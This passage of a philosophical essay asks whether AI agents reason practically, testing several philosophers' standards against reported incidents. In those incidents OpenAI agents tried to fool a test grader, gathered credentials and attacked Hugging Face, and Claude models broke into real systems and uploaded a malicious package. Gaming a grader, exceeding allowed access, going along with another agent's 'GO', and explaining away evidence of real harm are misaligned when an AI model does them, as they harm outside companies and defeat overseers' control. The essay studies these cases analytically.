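The counterfactual is plausible for an agent still trying to pass its own task. It is less certain for the agents that, as OpenAI describes them, no longer reasoned about their own tasks and instead sought access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The group wanted these in order to fool the grader, so learning the truth about the grader would have removed the reason to collect them. But an agent that had lost track of that reason might have kept collecting them, as the overtrained rats kept pressing.

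The evidence for the agents' reasons also has a weakness. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and warn that its summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. But the agents worked for days, far longer than a single forward pass, so at least some of their reasoning must have passed through the text.

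Millière's defence doesn't extend to everything Patel wrote. If we know that an agent's goal is to learn about the grader, we can predict what it will look for next. Calling the agents a "civilisation" helps us predict much less, and it suggests a unity that the group often lacked. One agent complained that others were blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. A precise account of the goal also supports Catalini's remark about escape, since these agents went onto the internet to pass a test, and it doesn't imply that they felt anything. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who counts an AI as having wants if its outward behaviour can reasonably be seen as fulfilling aims that came from its training, a definition under which these agents wanted to pass.

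### The decisions behind the agents

Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, objects on political grounds to asking only what a model is trying to do. He accepts that the question can be useful, but argues that asking it alone presents the model as a "system from nowhere", with no history of decisions behind it, and so shifts accountability from the company to the machine. He wants people also to ask what the designers were trying to get the model to do.

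ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so OpenAI had given many agents an impossible task. It had also trained agents in ways that sometimes rewarded elaborate cheating, and it ran the test without the safeguards it applies to its products. When OpenAI later put a model into ChatGPT's usual set-up, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. As early as late May, an OpenAI team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs.

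These decisions explain why the agents were able and inclined to attack a company. They don't explain why the agents chose Hugging Face or why they continued once they had the flag. To explain that, we need to mention what the agents were looking for and what they had wrongly concluded about the grader. The people who made the decisions are still responsible for them. Someone who mentions only the agents' aims may be trying to protect those people, but the remedy is to mention the decisions as well. Salvaggio similarly writes that the two kinds of explanation work in tandem, so he and Millière disagree less about how to explain the incident than about which explanation people are likely to neglect.

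### Discounting evidence

Anthropic reported similar incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them online. In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. It withdrew this interpretation in September. It now thinks that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs.

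The charge that the model discounted evidence presupposes that it represented the question of whether its surroundings were real, registered signs bearing on the answer, and gave them less weight than it should have. A system that merely fails to respond to evidence, like a thermostat with a broken sensor, doesn't discount it. Anthropic adds that the model erred in a convenient direction, towards whatever justified carrying on.

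Suppose a model starts out 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, because its instructions say so. It then sees a sign that is five times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 20 to 1, so it should still be 95 per cent sure. After three independent signs of this strength, it should be only 44 per cent sure. A model could therefore reasonably dismiss one such sign, but these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the signs accumulated.

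Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs that the original had received, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. This suggests bias, but the copies presumably also lacked the instruction that everything was simulated, which would change how a sensible reader judged the outputs. A better comparison would keep the instruction and remove the task, so that the model had nothing to gain from either answer.

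Another experiment casts doubt on whether the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation affected its behaviour. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited what it had seen to make a simulation less credible. The model acknowledged possible real harm more often, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. In several places it had also noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

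Over most of that range, then, the model's action does not seem to have depended on the premise "this is only a simulation." The model may have reasoned competently from means to end (this step will get me closer to the flag) and added a justification that made no difference. If so, "biased reasoning" describes the justification better than the choice. But the model did stop when it was certain, so the question of whether it was in a simulation had some effect on what it did.

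Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. So a premise about permission did affect the model's action, and its fault was that it hardly ever checked that premise.

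### Whose end it was

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents. OpenAI's agents also began with an assigned task, though some later took up projects from one another. This raises the question of whether passing the test was ever the agents' own end.

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of his paper in the journal *Mind & Language*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) grants that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he argues that people impose those purposes from outside, whereas living things have their own, which arise together with their goal-directed behaviour. He says that an AI system's purposes are still imposed from outside when it pursues a goal that its makers did not intend.

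An unintended goal can serve an imposed one. Suppose a driver asks a navigation program for the fastest route and it sends her lorry down a lane too narrow for it. Nobody wanted the lorry there, but the program chose the lane to serve the driver's purpose. Similarly, OpenAI did not give its agents the purpose of attacking Hugging Face, but their focus on the grader came from a test that OpenAI had set and from training that rewarded success.

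Shea's view differs from an older argument, which *Machine Intentions* attributes to sceptics about robots, that a machine cannot act of its own accord because its design completely determines its purpose and function. The agents' behaviour makes that argument hard to maintain, because most of what they did wasn't in any specification. Shea's view doesn't depend on the designers having foreseen anything. He also doesn't hold that only living things could ever have purposes of their own, and he sees tiny hints that AI systems may be moving towards having them.

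Training resembles natural selection in one respect, which creates a difficulty for Shea. A tendency to study the grader may have survived training because it led to reward, as a tendency to look for food survived because it kept animals alive. If such a history were enough to give something a purpose, the agents would have a purpose of their own. One possible answer is that eating sustains the animal that looks for food, while passing ExploitGym does not keep an agent running. Another is that people chose the reward, but people also chose which sheepdogs to breed, and a sheepdog seems to have its own desire to herd sheep.

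### Agents without desires

Patrick Butlin, another philosopher, distinguishes agency from desire. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of university lecture slides, he counts a system as an agent if its sensitivity to instrumental value can explain what it does. Such a system changes in response to information about its goals, so that it becomes more likely to take actions that lead to them over several steps. A plain thermostat doesn't qualify, because its success is due entirely to what the engineer knew. OpenAI's agents appear to qualify, because they learned in training which kinds of move worked and, during the test, changed their plans based on what they read about the grader.

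Having a desire takes more. Butlin uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds, though he sees nothing good about doing so. The state combines with his beliefs to produce the right movements, yet it gives him no reason to turn on radios and has no connection with anything else he cares about. Butlin therefore adds two conditions:

- The system must use the state in practical reasoning, by which he means a process of selecting actions that succeeds or fails according to whether the actions serve the system's objectives.
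- The system must acquire and revise such states in ways that tend to make them cohere. People do this when frustration makes them give up one of two conflicting aims, or when they reflect on an aim and endorse it.

Butlin applies this to the characters in a simulated town, each run by a language model with a stored memory and a list of goals. One character, told to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected suggestions. Butlin counts the characters as agents but denies that they have desires, because the designers fixed their goals and the characters reflected only on their memories.

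The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a less clear case. Unlike Radioman's urge, their goal came up against other considerations. One agent wrote that they should do no unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A person who overcame a scruple so easily would not seem to have settled the matter by reflection. Other agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left.

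In an earlier paper, *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), Shea argues that the ability to pursue goals is not enough for agency. When a model runs as many agents at once, and some attack a company while others refuse to, the model as a whole has little unity of purpose, though a single agent might have enough.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini disagree with Butlin, arguing that language agents plausibly have beliefs and desires on nearly every leading theory of the mind. They exclude puppets by adding that a thing has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This condition doesn't exclude most of the agents in the incident, because nobody at OpenAI had any beliefs about what those agents were doing.

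### Calculating for someone else's end

Even if Shea and Butlin are right, the agents may still have calculated means to ends. A travel agent who has to get a customer to Leeds by noon compares train arrival times and books the 9:15. She may not care whether he gets there, but she works out the means as carefully as he would. She may have taken on his end for the sake of her own, such as keeping her job. That may explain why she does the work, but she would compare the trains in the same way if she were doing him a favour.

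A chess coach can even work out how White could force a draw when neither she nor White wants one. She has calculated means to an end that nobody has, but she reaches only a belief about which move would force the draw. For her calculation to be practical reasoning, the end must help produce an action or an intention. The end need not have originated with the reasoner, and the reasoner need not value it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a weaker requirement still, since it defines agency as the ability to model what one's possible actions would lead to and explicitly includes artificial agents.

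An agent that gets its end from someone else may, like the chess program, have no way of deciding that the end isn't worth the effort. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they reasoned. The agents that withdrew objected to the attack, but their messages give no sign that they had asked whether a passing score in ExploitGym was worth having.

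## What would justify the attribution: the philosophical standards applied to the cases

Two philosophers could agree about what went on inside the agents that attacked Hugging Face and still disagree about whether to call it practical reasoning. One might require that an agent understand its own reasons, while the other might require only the right kind of computation, or behaviour that is hard to explain except as practical reasoning.

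Some people see no need to compare these standards because they think no computer program, or no language model, could meet any of them.

### Searle's thirsty lawn

In 1992, John Searle compared three sentences about thirst. When someone who has drunk nothing all day says "I am thirsty", she reports a real mental state. When she says that her lawn is thirsty, she is speaking figuratively. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way. Intentionality is the property of being about something. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) explains that Searle credits the thirsty person with intrinsic intentionality and the French sentence with derived intentionality. The lawn has only "as-if" intentionality, meaning that it has none.

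Searle thought that a computer running a program is like the lawn. His best-known argument, from 1980, describes a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room, using a rule book in English to choose which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside think he understands their questions, but he understands nothing, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks. Similarly, a man who knew nothing about chess could work through a chess program by hand and play good moves without thinking about bishops or checkmate.

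The lawn is a poor comparison for some of the machines discussed so far, because nothing in a lawn stands for a possible watering and changes what the lawn does. When researchers wrote the start of a new route into the Sokoban network, the player followed it. Searle could accept this result and still say that the network contains only numbers, which the researchers interpret as a route. To answer him, we need an account of how a state can be about something without anyone interpreting it.

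Millière and Buckner describe such an account. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state has the function of carrying it. The state can get this function from evolution or training, and having it makes mistakes possible. If a state in a frog's brain evolved to detect flies, the frog makes a mistake when a bee triggers that state. Training shaped the Sokoban network's stored paths because they helped get boxes onto targets, so a path that runs through a wall is a mistake whether or not anyone is looking at it.

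Searle could object that this intentionality is still derived, because people set up the training. Cappelen and Dever reply that human thoughts also get much of their content from outside the thinker. In their example, Alex can think that quarks come in three colours only because she has learned the words from other people. Even her perceptual beliefs get their content from evolution. This is a good reply to the objection, but Searle also said that a conscious feeling of thirst makes the thirsty person's statement true. If practical reasoning requires consciousness, none of the experiments on machines shows that they engage in it.

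However, people seem to draw some conclusions without being conscious of doing so. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions* (2018), cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" and then saw p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice it. This made q come to mind more readily. Seeing q instead did not make p come to mind more readily, so the effect was not just an association between the two.

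### "It only predicts the next token"

A narrower denial is that language models do nothing but predict tokens, since they learned by predicting tokens. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it.

The argument leaves out later training, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers and, for reasoning models, on whether the answers are correct. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but "reproducing" does not describe what a person is doing when she does long division. Training to predict text likewise favours any internal process that improves the predictions, and working out where a sentence is going may be one such process.

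Cappelen and Dever call the same kind of inference the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. They also consider a sceptic who says that token prediction fully explains everything a model does. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that the sceptic begs the question by leaving abilities such as understanding out of "everything". Their second reply is too quick, because a sceptic could describe the behaviour neutrally, as a series of words, and ask whether we need to mention reasoning to explain it. Experiments can help answer that. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "like" on the way to "rabbit", an explanation that left out the planned word would have missed one of the causes.

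A more careful sceptic says that models succeed only on tasks close enough to their training examples. Millière and Buckner take this seriously, because small changes to a problem can make a model fail. But this hypothesis is about how a model performs a particular task, so it may be true of one task and false of another. Rejecting the argument from token prediction therefore removes an objection to attributing practical reasoning to a language model, but gives us no reason to attribute it.

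### Korsgaard's standard: guidance by a norm

Christine Korsgaard holds that practical reasoning requires a self-aware agent whose actions are guided by the norm of taking the means to one's ends. The best argument for this is that people can fail by a standard their own intentions set. Suppose a woman intends to make tea, knows she must boil water, and has the kettle in front of her, but sits there doing nothing. Unless she gives up the idea of tea, she is being irrational. A thermostat that leaves the heat off in a cold room fails to do what its owner wants, but it is not irrational.

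In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung takes from Korsgaard the idea that someone acting for a reason must be able to represent it as a reason. Dung adds that the person may also need to be able to reflect on the reason and endorse or reject it. Without some such requirement, a person might count as acting for a reason because her brain's motor system performed a calculation that she can neither experience nor reflect on.

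The main objection to this standard is that it excludes too much. Millière and Buckner report that many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject accounts of this kind because much reasoning may occur unconsciously or in animals. The requirement that a reasoner take her premises to support her conclusion could be weakened. *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology* (Melis 2026) outlines an unreflective way of meeting it, based on rational dispositions and on research into animal reasoning. If that is enough, an agent could treat a consequence as a reason without being able to think about its reasons. But the difference between the woman with the kettle and the thermostat would then have to lie in how each is disposed to respond, and we could look for her dispositions in a machine.

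### The computational standard: rules and contents

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask what makes one thought follow from another by inference and not by mere association. They call the simplest kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A step from one mental state to another is of this kind if:

- both states have parts arranged as words are in a sentence;
- the step follows a logical rule that applies because of how those parts are arranged;
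- nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

Someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow may go on to think that Bertha is a cow. The same rule would take her from "red car" to "car". She need not know the rule or think about it, because her mind simply works that way, and this avoids Lewis Carroll's regress.

This standard gives a way to test for inference. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that she has been the victim of an elaborate prank, will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. A mere association between "banana" and "yellow" would weaken only after she had many times encountered one without the other. The devaluation test likewise tests whether behaviour changes without a series of disappointing presses.

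The standard is also close to the distinction between an if-then calculation and a cached policy. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a person who goes from thinking that apples are red to thinking that they are coloured makes an inference only if she also represents, and uses, the fact that red things are coloured. Otherwise the step is an association. Similarly, someone who reaches for the tap when she sees her kitchen has not inferred anything unless she also represents what filling the kettle will do.

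This account is harder to apply to the final step of practical reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum contrast their built-in rules with the practical syllogism. A person who wants tea and believes that boiling the kettle will get her some will normally boil it, but she may hold back because she thinks the noise will wake the baby. They say that no such belief could interrupt a built-in rule, although a lapse of memory could. So a person's predictions about the kettle may be bare inferential transitions even if her decision to switch it on is not one.

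Nicholas Shea's contrast, as Millière and Buckner present it, is less strict. Some computations depend on the particular contents they link. For example, a language model may have learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Other computations apply the same procedure whatever the contents, as when a person reasons from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". These general procedures need not be logical rules or work on anything like sentences.

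Neural networks can learn such procedures. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to trace variables in short programs. If a program sets *a* to 5, then *b* to *a*, then *c* to *b*, the network has to find that *c* is 5. It started with shallow rules of thumb, then developed a general method that works for any names and values.

Human reasoning does not always meet the computational standard either. People accept invalid arguments more often when they find the conclusions believable. They also do better on a well-known logic puzzle when it is about catching underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) proposes replacing the sharp division between association and inference with a continuum from merely causal steps to conscious inferences in language. That seems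 right for many of the networks discussed here, so whether they infer will sometimes be a matter of degree.

### Buckner's lower bound: similarity and mental models

In 2019, Cameron Buckner proposed a minimum standard for inference that animals without language could meet. On his account, an animal can reason by judging similarity, using mental maps or models and rules of thumb that suit its environment. Suppose a monkey wants to crack a nut and finds a stone she has never seen before. She picks it up because it is hard and heavy like the stones that have worked, and ignores its colour. In effect, she classifies the stone as something that will crack the nut, without needing a sentence in her head or a rule of logic.

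Buckner's proposal is attractive because it explains why so much animal behaviour is flexible without crediting animals with a language of thought. But a cached policy can also extend to new situations by similarity. Someone who habitually reaches for the tap in her own kitchen may do the same in a friend's. The proposal needs to require that the similarities the animal uses depend on what it wants. If the monkey wanted somewhere to sit, she should look for a broad, flat stone instead.

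Millière and Buckner say that a language model would meet the lower bound only if general, structure-sensitive procedures guided the changes in its internal states. Activating memorised input-output pairs would not be enough. The inclusive approach may also blur the line between practical and theoretical reasoning. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* accepts this consequence of basing inference on standards of success in an environment. If it does blur the line, meeting the lower bound shows that a system infers something, but we also need to see that the inference leads to an act.

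### Cappelen and Dever's standard: what a system evidently does

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that we can leave the inside of the machine alone. They start from what they regard as plain observation. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that one ability brings others with it:

1. Anything that answers questions performs actions.
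2. Anything that performs actions has intentions.
3. Anything that has intentions has goals.
4. Anything that can select actions to achieve its goals can reason practically.

They conclude that ChatGPT makes plans, reasons about how to carry them out and acts on them. They mean this literally, unlike an instrumentalist, who attributes reasoning to a model only because doing so is useful.

Their best argument is that we treat people this way. We conclude that a friend went to the kitchen to make tea without examining her neurons. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more cautious version, that we should attribute mental states to a system that appears to have them unless we find evidence against doing so. They think this works for states that don't require much, such as beliefs and desires, but advise more caution about conscious experience.

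Cappelen and Dever also doubt that looking inside a system would help. If neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought about Aristotle, that would not show that the person was representing Argentina, because the researcher who sees Argentina in the pattern has supplied the content. This objection is fair against labels for parts of a network but weaker against interventions. In the Sokoban experiments, researchers used their reading of the activations to predict where the player would go, and those predictions would have failed if they had only imagined the content.

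A more serious problem is the step from selecting actions for a goal to reasoning practically. A rat acting from habit looks just like one that calculates until experimenters devalue the food. Cappelen and Dever could correctly answer that this test is itself behavioural, but the need for it shows that casual observation is not enough. Even such tests may not settle the matter because, as Rajcic and Søgaard argue, an observer can draw finer distinctions between goals than any set of movements could reveal.

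Failures are hard to interpret too. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect she has memorised the answers. But a model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word in chunks rather than letter by letter, much as a short-sighted person may misread a sign. Social scientists face a similar choice when people in another culture do something that seems absurd. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, think social scientists' methods can help us decide when a model's behaviour is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms. The grid-world agent that kept collecting useless keys would be a good test case for these methods.

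### How the nine cases compare

In this table, "contested" means people who accept a standard could still disagree about the case, and "unknown" means the necessary evidence is missing.

| Case | Demanding (Korsgaard) | Computational (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, Shea) | Inclusive (Buckner) | Behaviour-based (Cappelen and Dever) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and habitual human action | Contested for fluent acts | Varies with the skill | Varies with the skill | Yes |
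| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Rats pressing levers | No | Unknown | Yes after short training | Yes after short training |
| Chess programs | No | Yes for written search, contested for Leela | Yes for written search, in some positions for Leela | Yes |
| Sokoban network | No | Contested | Yes | Yes |
| Models writing couplets | No evidence | Unknown | Contested | Contested |
| Grid-world agent | No evidence | Unknown | Unknown | Yes for reaching the goal, contested for the key |
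| Reasoning models | Contested | Contested | Yes for some tasks | Yes |
| Agents in the Hugging Face incident | Contested | Unknown | Probably | Yes |

The thermostat gets "no" even in the last column, because its three-line rule explains everything it does. A general-purpose agent of the kind described in the theorem about world models would get "yes" in that column but "unknown" in the others, because the theorem concerns only the agent's choices.

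Whether the typist meets the demanding standard is contested, because she can reflect on her reasons but usually doesn't. A defender of Korsgaard's view can say that the ability is enough. Fluent typing would then still count as rational, but meeting the standard would no longer show that she reasoned while she typed.

The dispute over the Sokoban network is about format and generality. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that every part of a picture of a banana is a picture of part of the scene, whereas only certain parts of a sentence are meaningful. The network's stored paths are maps, which are like pictures in this respect, so the network fails their test. It does better on Shea's test because it extends a path in the same way at every square and for every box. But the fact it applies is about pushing boxes and would be useless for any other subject. Leela is similar in that one of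 its connections works for whichever squares a line of play uses, while other parts are specific to knights or rooks.

For the couplets, the inclusive entry depends on whether Haiku represented "like" as leading to "rabbit" or had only stored an association between them. The last column is contested because we can't tell from the finished lines when the model chose the rhyme. Because the end here is itself a word, this case avoids one common doubt about language models, whether training on text can give their states the function of representing the world outside it.

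Reasoning models have some claim to meet the computational standard because their written steps are sentences. When researchers altered a step in a chain of facts about invented names, Qwen3-4B usually reached a matching answer, which it could not have learned by association. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that language models can form a general procedure for syllogisms, though their knowledge of the world sometimes overrides it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who allow for errors when one system interrupts another, would not count this against the models. However, the chains of facts ended in answers, not actions. In the test where an agent moved files, changing only what the trace said about a lock almost never changed what the agent did.

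Under the demanding standard, it is hard to tell reflection from text that reads like it. The agents that called the attack on Hugging Face unethical and left behaved as we would expect of agents that can reject a reason. The agent that gave up its objection at the word "GO" is less convincing, though people also give in easily, and we don't usually conclude that they can't reflect. To find out, researchers would have to change what an agent writes about its reasons and see whether its behavior changes to match.

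### Shea on coherence

A system may calculate well on each occasion and still undermine its own goals. In Shea's example, he is at a buffet and wants both food and his friends' good opinion, so he doesn't gorge himself. If he held back for the sake of his reputation and then stuffed himself a minute later, he would achieve neither aim. An agent therefore needs to weigh its goals against one another in a fairly stable way.

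Shea argues that instrumentalist accounts of agency already include the coherence requirement, because they attribute goals on the basis of a pattern in behaviour, and there is no such pattern unless the behaviour is fairly coherent. Realists attribute goals on the basis of internal representations, which might conflict to any degree, so their accounts must also require mechanisms that keep a system's goals from undermining one another. Shea calls the directedness that instrumentalists rely on, which we can establish from behaviour alone, "outcome-directedness". He reserves "goal-directedness" for directedness that depends on real representations inside the system, which is narrower than the broad sense of "goal-directed" that covers the thermostat.

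He adds that the need grows with the system's sophistication, because a system with more ways of choosing what to do can defeat itself in more ways. The thermostat has one goal and nothing to reconcile. The Sokoban network has several boxes to move, and its competing routes suppress each other until only one remains, which is a simple mechanism of the required kind. Coherence is much harder to maintain in an agent that can work for days and pick up new projects.

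Coherence is a convincing requirement for being an agent, but a single calculation can do without it. A woman who has resolved to give up caffeine but makes tea anyway may still have reasoned well about how to make it. So a realist could find an if-then calculation in a machine with hopelessly conflicting goals. Shea's argument casts doubt on whether the machine as a whole, rather than only some part of it, is doing the reasoning. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, so he does not need to say exactly how much of it an agent must have.

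### Profiles instead of verdicts

Other philosophers would replace the question of whether a machine is an agent with a description of how it is one. Dung uses five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness**: a system has this minimally if it keeps seeking some state, as bacteria avoid harmful substances. It has a high level if it chooses acts by their predicted outcomes.
- **Autonomy**: it can start acting by itself, and it relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
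- **Efficacy**: it can affect the world without help.
- **Planning**: it can make choices that depend on one another over a long period.
- **Intentionality**: it can act for reasons, which Dung thinks may require reflecting on them.

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has very little efficacy but scores high on the other dimensions. A chatbot that waits for a prompt and produces only text lacks autonomy and efficacy, however well it plans. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would score much higher on both.

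On this scheme, an if-then calculation raises a system's level of goal-directedness but does not by itself give it intentionality. Patrick Butlin argued that a model-based system acts for reasons because it represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals. Dung replies that this is only the higher form of goal-directedness, and that acting for a reason, as traditionally understood, requires more. Butlin and Dung disagree partly about the word "reason", since both accept the same description of what the system computes.

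In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A light switch that responds to motion has hardly any of them. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it can swim towards light and find somewhere on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and start itself when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents of a modest kind.

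Several of their capacities correspond to steps in Fodor's model of considered action. They define "expectation" as assigning expected values to the available acts, and "decision-making" as selecting an act by those values or another criterion. They also include learning from the difference between what a system expected and what happened, which Fodor's model leaves out. The Sokoban network plans its routes, but it would score low on learning because its weights no longer change after training. A rat that presses a lever out of habit can still learn from the results.

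These profiles are more informative than a yes or no, and they make it easier to see what two philosophers disagree about. They are less useful for explaining a particular act, because they describe only what a system can do. For example, Leela can look ahead, which would count in its favour on either list, but in thousands of puzzles it represented the winning line and played a different move.
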